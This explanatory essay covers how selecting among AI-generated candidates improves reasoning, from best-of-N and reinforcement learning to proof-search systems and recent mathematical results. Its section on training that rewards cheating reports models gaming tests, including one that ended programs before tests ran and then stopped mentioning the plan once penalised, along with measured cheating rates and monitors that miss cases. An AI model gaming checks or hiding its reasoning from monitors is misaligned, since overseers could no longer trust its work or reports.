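Testers often judge longer professional work against many small criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported results on questions about long professional documents, for which experts had written 1,275 criteria. An answer counted only if it met every criterion for its task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 33.2% of tasks. This standard is strict, since an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria has only a 35% chance of meeting all ten. Lists like these could help a program select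 among drafts, but someone would have to write a good list for each new task.

When the criteria are hard to write down, people can compare two pieces of work without knowing which model made them, as Artificial Analysis has them do for interactive 3D scenes. These comparisons can train a reward model for writing or design, but selecting strongly for high scores from that model brings back the problem that Gao and colleagues measured. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, and a model could have learned such behaviour in training without any selection among finished answers.

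Strategy is probably the hardest of these fields. A company may wait years to learn whether a plan worked, and it never finds out how the rejected plans would have done. That leaves little reliable data for training a selector.

### Knowing that no candidate is good enough

Best-of-N always returns an answer, even if all N candidates are bad. To abstain, a selector has to determine whether the best candidate is good enough, which is harder than ranking the candidates.

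Tests of factual knowledge give some evidence of how well models do this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and allows the model to say that it doesn't know. The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). If two models each failed to give the right answer to 40 questions out of 100, a model with a 59% rate would give about 24 wrong answers, while a model with a 4% rate would give one or two and would mostly admit that it didn't know.

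A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test therefore also has a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in October, so its caution didn't come from declining every question.

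Most tests of AI models have no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives companies a reason to train models to attempt every question. If so, the rate reflects what training rewarded as well as what the model can recognise. It can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a revised set of questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean the newer model guesses more.

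These figures concern the model's internal judgement about facts, and a program that draws several answers may get a better warning. Giannone and colleagues found that uncertainty near the ends of the answers was a fairly good sign that a mathematics problem was too hard for their model. When a problem that the model almost always fails is compared with one that it doesn't, the first has the higher uncertainty at least 79% of the time. The program could use this signal to stop and ask for help, although about one comparison in five may be misleading.

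### What people use in place of exact checks

People choose careers, treatments and government policies without exact checks, and their judgement is fallible, so a machine shouldn't need exact checks to match human cognition. However, recognising a right answer often takes much of the knowledge needed to produce one. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four options each. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with doctorates get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with access to the web. Guessing would get 25%.

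Considering only a few options helps people choose well. With three candidates, the distance in Gao and colleagues' formula is only 0.43, compared with 5.9 for 1,000, so a person with flawed judgement is unlikely to pick an option that looks far better than it is. This works only if the few options are fairly good. If one in five is right, a person who wrongly accepts 10% of bad options will still be right about 71% of the time, as the first table shows.

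People also keep checking after they choose. A fire commander can change the plan if the fire doesn't respond as expected. A doctor can start a treatment, see whether the patient improves, and try another if not. Neither has to be certain at the start if the first choice does no serious harm and the results come soon enough to act on.

Other people can also check an answer. A second verifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and a second doctor or a scientific reviewer may do so because of different training. Reputation is a weaker substitute, but someone who can't judge a legal argument may still know which lawyer has given good advice before. It isn't clear how much each of these checks contributes to good human judgement.

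A program can use most of the same substitutes. It can try a small step, measure the result, consult a differently trained model or ask a person. But these add outside information, so success with them supports the weak form of the claim more than the strong form.

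## Training a model to search within its own reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one isn't working. OpenAI published few details of the method. According to *o1 a technical primer*, o1 has no explicit search algorithm like the one in Tree of Thoughts, and any searching happens in the text it writes.

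OpenAI's results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, let us roughly compare improving the generator with adding an outer loop.

| Model | One answer per problem | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added four points to GPT-4o's score and nine to o1's, while replacing GPT-4o with o1 added 65. The comparison somewhat favours o1, because each of its answers takes much more computation. OpenAI also hasn't explained how else the two models differ. Selecting among o1's answers still helped, and choosing from 1,000 of them with a trained scoring function raised its score to 93%. In the 2024 programming Olympiad, a specially trained version of o1 scored 213 points, but it would have averaged 156 if it had picked its submissions at random.

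### One update, step by step

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, a network that has only learned to predict text. At each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known result or when its code passed tests. The program also rewarded it for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but nobody showed the model how to reason.

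The training procedure then compares each answer with the others in its group:

relative score = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in a group of four is right and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These scores determine how strongly the procedure raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens. To keep training stable, the procedure limits each change and penalizes moving too far from an earlier version of the network.

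Suppose the generator is a model that can give only four answers to a question, each with a probability of 25%. If the group contains each answer once, a fairly large update raises the right answer's probability to 31% and lowers the others to 23% each. If the groups that follow match the model's current probabilities, the right answer reaches about 87% after ten updates. Unlike best-of-N, this training preserves the selected answer, as Campbell's theory requires.

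A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update on one problem also affects its answers to others. The score covers the whole answer, so training reinforces a useless step in a right answer as much as the step that solved the problem. The useful steps stand out only over many answers.

The next table applies the formula to groups of 16, ignoring the reward for format.

| Right answers in the group | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
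|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a strong effect, but the model learns nothing from a group without any successes. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem, only about 1.6% of groups will contain a right answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the AIME with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers per problem raised it to 86.7%.

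### What the trained model writes

As training went on, the answers grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and found their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. In one answer about an equation with nested square roots, a partly trained version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

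DeepSeek treats this as a strategy that the model developed by itself, but there are two reasons for caution. "Wait" became common only after about step 8,000, and the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so some of the change may reflect the extra room. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues themselves think this data enabled it to produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to work on.

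When a model tries several approaches in one text, later attempts can use the results of earlier ones, whereas 100 independent samples may all repeat the same mistake. The model can also stop early on an easy question. But a bad assumption near the beginning can affect everything that follows, which may be one reason why voting among separate answers still helps.

### Whether the habits cause the gains

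Checking and backing up could be side effects of training that don't contribute to the improvement. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers trained two small models of similar size with the same reinforcement learning. Both scored low at first, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

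Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did. The researchers therefore trained Llama on worked examples that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Examples padded with meaningless text to the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra length alone.

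This is good evidence that the habits matter, at least in a game that rewards trial and error. It also shows how much the result of selection depends on the starting generator, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. When the examples included four habits, training strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

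Copying the outward signs of reflection doesn't make a model reason better. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model, Qwen3-4B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on 120 AIME problems. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a simple rule, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

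Using the trained model for some of the tokens worked much better. Both models predicted the next token of the same unfinished answer, and wherever their most probable tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. The base model wrote the rest. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, close to the trained model's own 19.3%. Starting every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, accounted for about a third of the total improvement from training.

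In a sample of successful answers, most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, not signs of reflection. Each one affects what the base model writes next, and the borrowing nearly doubled the length of the answers. So a few choices can redirect the rest of the reasoning, but the experiment doesn't separate choices that select between approaches from those that improve an approach.

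*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model could write reasoning that is easy to check but has no influence on its final answer. Rewarding right answers doesn't rule this out, so text that reads like a search is only partial evidence that the model searched.

### Does the training add any new ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were more accurate with one try per problem. As the number of tries rose to tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test with 128 tries, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead of its trained version by about nine percentage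 points.

Suppose that a base model has a 20% chance of solving problem A on each try and a 1% chance of solving problem B. Training raises the chance for A to 80%, but it makes the model less likely to use the unusual approach that B needs, so the chance for B falls to 0.1%. The average success rate with one try rises from 10.5% to 40%. With 256 tries, both models almost always solve A, but the base model has a 92% chance of solving B and the trained model only 23%.

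Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes existing solutions easier to find. In the cases they examined, the base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's reasoning. Because a base model might guess the right number after enough tries, the researchers read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it seldom solved. It had found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

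A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many tries both had. The chess network gained from Stockfish's evaluations in a similar way. A generator can therefore learn new approaches from an outside source, even where reinforcement learning on its own answers hadn't produced them.

Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or the problems unsuitable. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They report that it solved some puzzles on which the starting model failed every time. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve still narrowed. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so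 the study didn't test reinforcement learning on a plain base model.

The choice of problems matters because training gets no signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training therefore gets no help from the problems that most need a new approach, and argues that a well-chosen sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original limit. In *QuestA* (2025), Jiazheng Li and colleagues instead supplied part of the solution to hard problems so that some attempts would succeed. This improved results whether the model was allowed one try or many.

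A model might also build new abilities from old ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. Afterwards, the model could combine more than two. Whether this is a new ability or a new use of existing ones depends partly on definition.

With unlimited tries, a base model could already produce almost any solution, so the whole dispute depends on how many tries are allowed. Yue and colleagues therefore use practical numbers of tries, and their result applies to that range.

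The experiment with borrowed tokens adds a complication. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with up to 256 tries per problem.

| Generator | Solved with 1 try | With 16 tries | With 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows are consistent with Yue and colleagues' results, because the trained model's lead disappears by 256 tries. But the mixture keeps nearly all of that lead on the first try and solves more problems than the trained model with more tries. The training had therefore produced useful choices that the trained model's lack of variety partly hid. The mixture's advantage over the base model at 256 tries could still be due to chance, and the mixture has to run both models for every token.

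Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the base model would improve if its more probable answers were sampled more often. Their method, power sampling, aimed to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so an answer twice as probable as another would become 16 times as probable. On 500 easier problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On the AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. So if training mainly concentrates probability on some of the answers the base model could already give, it favours those that pass the check, which are often not the base model's most probable answers.

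### What this means for the two forms of the claim

Yue and colleagues' result gives the strong form some support. On many problems, an unchanged base model with an exact check and a few hundred tries can match a model that went through expensive training. But the outer loop needs that check for every new question, whereas the trained model needed it only during training and can then answer correctly even when nobody knows the right answer.

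The results fit the weak form better. Selection clearly produced a large improvement, but most of the selection happened in training, before the user asked anything, and it changed the generator. It also required a generator that was already capable. The base model had learned to predict text by adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more likely, without proposing several candidates and rejecting most of them. Much of a reasoning model's ability therefore comes from something other than selection, unless "selection" covers every kind of learning.

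### When training rewards cheating

Training reinforces any answer that passes the check, even one that passes for the wrong reason. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests one time in five, and it occasionally finds a way to pass without solving the task. If three honest answers and one cheat pass in a group of 16, all four get the same relative score, +1.73. Since the cheat always passes and honest attempts usually fail, training will tend to make cheating more common.

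Training with a flawed check can teach a model a habit that it carries over to other tasks, whereas a flawed selector in best-of-N affects only the answers it chooses. Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models for mathematics and programming because these proved easy to exploit. When they used one to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance at competitive programming fell. They therefore used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

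There is also direct evidence that deliberate shortcuts can spread in this way. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw a reasoning model learn during training to end a program before all the tests had run. The trick worked across many tasks and became common. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about such plans in its reasoning, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning the plan.

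Models now differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from 25 scenarios, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that such behaviour is "often learned in training".

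That is probably true in general, but Gray Swan's figures don't show what caused each model's rate. Reinforcement learning on checked answers is now standard at the leading companies, so its use alone can't explain a range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Some companies may have used tests that were harder to cheat on, or trained their models afterwards not to cheat. Outsiders can't tell which without comparing versions of the same model trained differently.

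The rates also depend on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on its own benchmark, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center says an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. If so, some models can do the task honestly but don't always do so without a reminder.

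Measuring how often models cheat requires another verifier, which can also make mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to check each tested model's reasoning and actions for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. A company that rewarded a model for passing such a monitor would risk training it to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

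## Open problems in mathematics and the contest between simple and elaborate search

Open problems in mathematics are an unusually good test of generate-and-select. The generator can't have memorised the answer, and the selector can be exact, such as a proof checker, which is far harder for a model to fool than a test suite or a monitor.

### Evolving programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In some problems, the goal is to find an object with certain properties, and a short program can check whether a candidate has them. In the card game Set, every card has four features with three possible values each. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians call the general version, with any number of features, the cap set problem. With eight features there are 6,561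 cards, and until 2023 the largest known collection without a set had 496.

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind then found one with 512. Their system, FunSearch, combined a language model with evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it. It searched for a program that would build the collection:

1. The researchers write a program that adds cards in order of priority and skips any that would complete a set. They leave the function that assigns the priorities for the system to improve.
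2. The system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring those that scored well, and shows them to the model.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. A computer runs it, counts the cards in the resulting collection, and discards versions that crash or take too long.
5. The system stores the remaining versions with their scores, and the loop repeats.

A slightly larger collection earns a slightly higher score, so the search can improve in small steps. FunSearch also kept its programs in separate groups and occasionally replaced the worst half of the groups with copies of programs from the better ones. This made it harder for one early success to dominate the search.

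FunSearch drew on the order of a million programs from its model. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2025, could work with thousands. It used stronger models and revised whole programs instead of a single function. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and the usual method needs 64.

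Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system and found that both the selection and the generator contributed. The results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of from earlier successes, and when the system used only a smaller model.

An evaluator of this kind can confirm that one object works, but it can't prove a general statement. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a way to add a proof. For one problem, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that produced good constructions, a second system proved the program correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

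The same approach now works with a simpler setup. In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the company QuEra had Claude Mythos 5 design circuits for quantum computers. The model wrote each design as a program, which an evaluator tested and scored by size. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, the results beat the best published designs on both measures of size in seven of eight tasks. In early experiments, the model tended to favor well-known approaches. The researchers made it develop several approaches in parallel and sometimes prompted it to think more broadly, which served much the same purpose as FunSearch's separate groups.

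### Aletheia and proofs in ordinary language

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. DeepMind's Aletheia writes such proofs in ordinary language. One part generates a solution, another checks it for errors, and the first revises it until the checker accepts it or the system gives up. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that Aletheia searches the web to confirm the theorems it cites. By early 2026 it had solved four open questions from a database of 700, according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind's Aletheia*. The questions came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind over a thousand problems of widely varying difficulty.

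In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released FirstProof, ten questions from their own research whose proofs they had not yet published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, with different underlying models, on these questions.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
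| 7 | Fatal error | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Version A solved four problems and version B solved five. The headline result of six out of ten counts a problem as solved if the better of the two answers was right, and the researchers used their own expertise to pick that answer. A mathematician given all 12 answers without that help would have had to find the three bad ones.

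Aletheia declined to answer four questions, which plain best-of-N never does. But Aletheia's own checker accepted Version A's proof for Problem 7, which relied on an unjustified claim that a certain number must be even. Gemini then reviewed the proof, judged it fixable, and revised it without removing the flaw. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also had difficulty refuting the claim precisely, partly because counterexamples are hard to find online.

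People had trouble with Problem 8 for a different reason. The seven experts mostly agreed about the mathematics, and none reported an error. They disagreed about whether the vague steps were acceptable in a proof that should need only minor revisions. Even specialists may not share a standard for the selector to apply to proofs in ordinary language.

### Evolving proofs with AlphaProof Nexus

Lean removes this ambiguity but creates a difficulty for evolutionary search. A proof is either complete or incomplete, so the checker gives no partial credit for a promising attempt. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus gets around this. It works on proof sketches, which are Lean files with placeholders where steps are missing:

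1. Gemini 3.1 Pro revises a sketch, using Lean's error messages. It can send the missing steps to AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning to prove statements in Lean.
2. A cheaper model compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts its verdicts into Elo ratings, as if the sketches were chess players.
3. A formula related to AlphaZero's picks the sketches to develop next, balancing high ratings against sketches that it has seldom tried.
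4. The search ends when a sketch has no placeholders left and a validator confirms that it proves the original theorem.

A fallible selector therefore guides the search, and an exact one decides when it is over.

The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two questions from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 the system failed to solve.

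Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent on the nine Erdős problems. It used the same model and received the same error messages as the full system, but had no shared collection of sketches, no ratings and no AlphaProof. With up to 100 attempts per problem, it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The researchers had chosen problems that the full system could solve, so the comparison was, if anything, biased in the full system's favour.

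Changing the generator had a greater effect than simplifying the loop. The simple agent solved none of the nine problems when it used either of two smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof's tree search also solved none.

The failures also show how the ratings could mislead. Many of the highest-rated sketches for unsolved problems put the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The agent kept doing this even after the researchers told it not to. Other sketches relied on supposedly established results that don't exist. None of these sketches counted as a success, because Lean still required a proof of each missing step.

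### A plain loop on the same conjectures

In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, used the 492 conjectures to test ordinary language models. Each model had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much of its budget remained. It worked in a loop until it had proved or disproved the conjecture or reached a limit, usually $50.

| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of each success |
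|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 (9%) | about $10 |
| Plain loop, with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| Plain loop, with GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Plain loop, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 (30%) | $10 |

The best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture. A more elaborate loop that let the model delegate work and keep a to-do list made no difference, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

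The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, the same logarithmic pattern that AlphaCode and the ARC entrants showed. If the pattern continued, raising the score from 44% to 64% would require increasing the spending limit from $200 to $20,000 per conjecture.

The simpler system found three times as many solutions, but it used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which came out two to three months after the other system's Gemini 3.1 Pro. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the loop and how much from the models. The conjectures may also be easier than the word "open" suggests, because probably few people had tried to prove them. DeepMind had asked Gemini to choose ones that were not famous and looked suitable for automatic proof, and for nearly half of them the catalogue lists no links or references about the sequence.

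### Simple and elaborate loops with the same model

To compare the designs fairly, researchers have to give them the same model and count the cost. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple harness of its own. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean reports the errors and the remaining goals. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks it against the original theorem. If the program rejects the proof, a model condenses the history into a summary of progress and lessons, and work continues on the same file until the proof passes or the money runs out. The harness includes no instructions to divide the problem into parts or to search in a particular way.

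The table compares h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five of the Erdős problems. All three systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system | 76% | $317 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, simple agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The full system's 76% comes from only 50 attempts, so the difference in success rates could be due to chance. The difference in cost is more impressive. The table also leaves out a sixth problem, Erdős 125. The full system solved it, but h1 failed in all 16 attempts because Lean ran out of time. Counting those failures would lower h1's average to about 69%.

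Other comparisons had similar results. Goedel-Architect plans the whole proof and assigns its parts to separate agents. With the same inexpensive DeepSeek model, its best configuration solved 597 of 672 undergraduate competition problems for an estimated $1.47 each, while h1 solved 598 for $1.08 each. Moalla and colleagues found only two of 707 benchmark problems that an elaborate system solved and h1 did not in the matching comparison.

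They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones. On the five Erdős problems, a single h1 attempt reached the 82.5% success rate for an average of $138, including failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. Later work in a long attempt can build on earlier results, as it can within a single train of thought. With larger budgets, though, repeated attempts reached higher success rates, presumably because some attempts get stuck.

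This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but Moalla and colleagues add that "simplicity alone is not enough". With the same model and budget, h1 solved 69 of 100 competition problems, while AxProverBase, an equally simple loop, solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed checks stopped at an invalid reference to a library file. Without its tools for searching the library and testing fragments, h1's score fell from 69 to 49.

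The length of each stretch of work between summaries also mattered. In another test with the same 100 problems, h1 solved 50 when it summarised after every step, 72 when it summarised every ten steps, and 60 when it summarised every 200. Summarising too often throws away useful detail, and very long histories seem to make models less effective. Detailed instructions also helped. On six Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to give up because a problem was open, did better than six attempts with a one-line prompt.

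Improving the model often helped more than improving the loop. On a test of 23 graduate-level theorems, an elaborate system called MerLean solved 10 with Claude Opus 4.7, and h1 solved 9 with the same model. With its successor, Opus 4.8, h1 solved 13.

These results favour simple harnesses, but they support the strong form of the claim less than they seem to, because Lean's error messages show the model what to fix, much as the feedback did in the ARC loops. Even the separate attempts in these experiments used such feedback. None of the comparisons tested a fixed model whose finished proofs Lean only accepted or rejected.

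h1 also works on a single file, and some results have needed far more. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the whole result into Lean. Moalla and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They leave open what kind of loop would work best at that scale.

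### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the 3-SAT problem, a computer has to set a row of switches to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition can be met in up to three ways, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". Checking one setting of the whole row is easy, but n switches have 2^n possible settings. Cleverer methods had reduced the worst case to roughly 1.31^n steps, which still grows exponentially.

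In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could escape this growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some fixed number δ above zero, solving 3-SAT takes at least

2^(δn) steps

in the worst case. It was, in effect, a conjecture about how far any method can improve on searching through candidates.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the ETH conjecture. However small δ is, the new algorithms need fewer steps than the formula gives on large enough problems. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so the result changes the theory without making any real search faster.

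Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof and that the company verified it in Lean the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the written paper but still refutes the hypothesis. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, three experts then spent ten days making the written proof readable.

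Much more is public about how the companies checked the proofs than about how the models found them. Accounts of the announcements don't reveal how many approaches the models tried, why they dropped the others, or whether an outside program chose among many runs. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are organising an independent review, asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it. Until such data has been studied, nobody outside the companies can say how much of the success came from selection while the models worked on the problems and how much came from their training.

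One indirect clue is that Geekweek describes the two proofs as nearly identical. Two separate searches would be unlikely to reach the same argument on the same day if each had found it by chance among a vast number of random candidates. Perhaps both models had improved enough, at about the same time, to be likely to generate that approach. They may also have drawn on the same published work.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

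The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula gives about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 as a statement about where the zeta function equals zero, implies that such errors stay small however far one counts.

The most detailed public account of a model generating ideas about the Riemann hypothesis is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026). It reports that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and compared their conjectures with previously calculated zeros of the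 zeta function. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they improved a long-standing result about how many of the zeros must satisfy it.

Anthropic says that the second session went much deeper than the first. This resembles the advantage of long attempts in h1, but there was only one session of each kind, so luck could explain the difference.

The proof came three months later, with Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, guiding the work. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov built a polynomial with repeated zeros at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so the degree limited the number of points. But mathematicians show that a zero is repeated by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing that works the same way.

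Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Reports differ on who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the idea, which it had after Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. Both quote Alpöge saying that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Claude's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, but it doesn't show how many other routes they tried. When Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude had worked on it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

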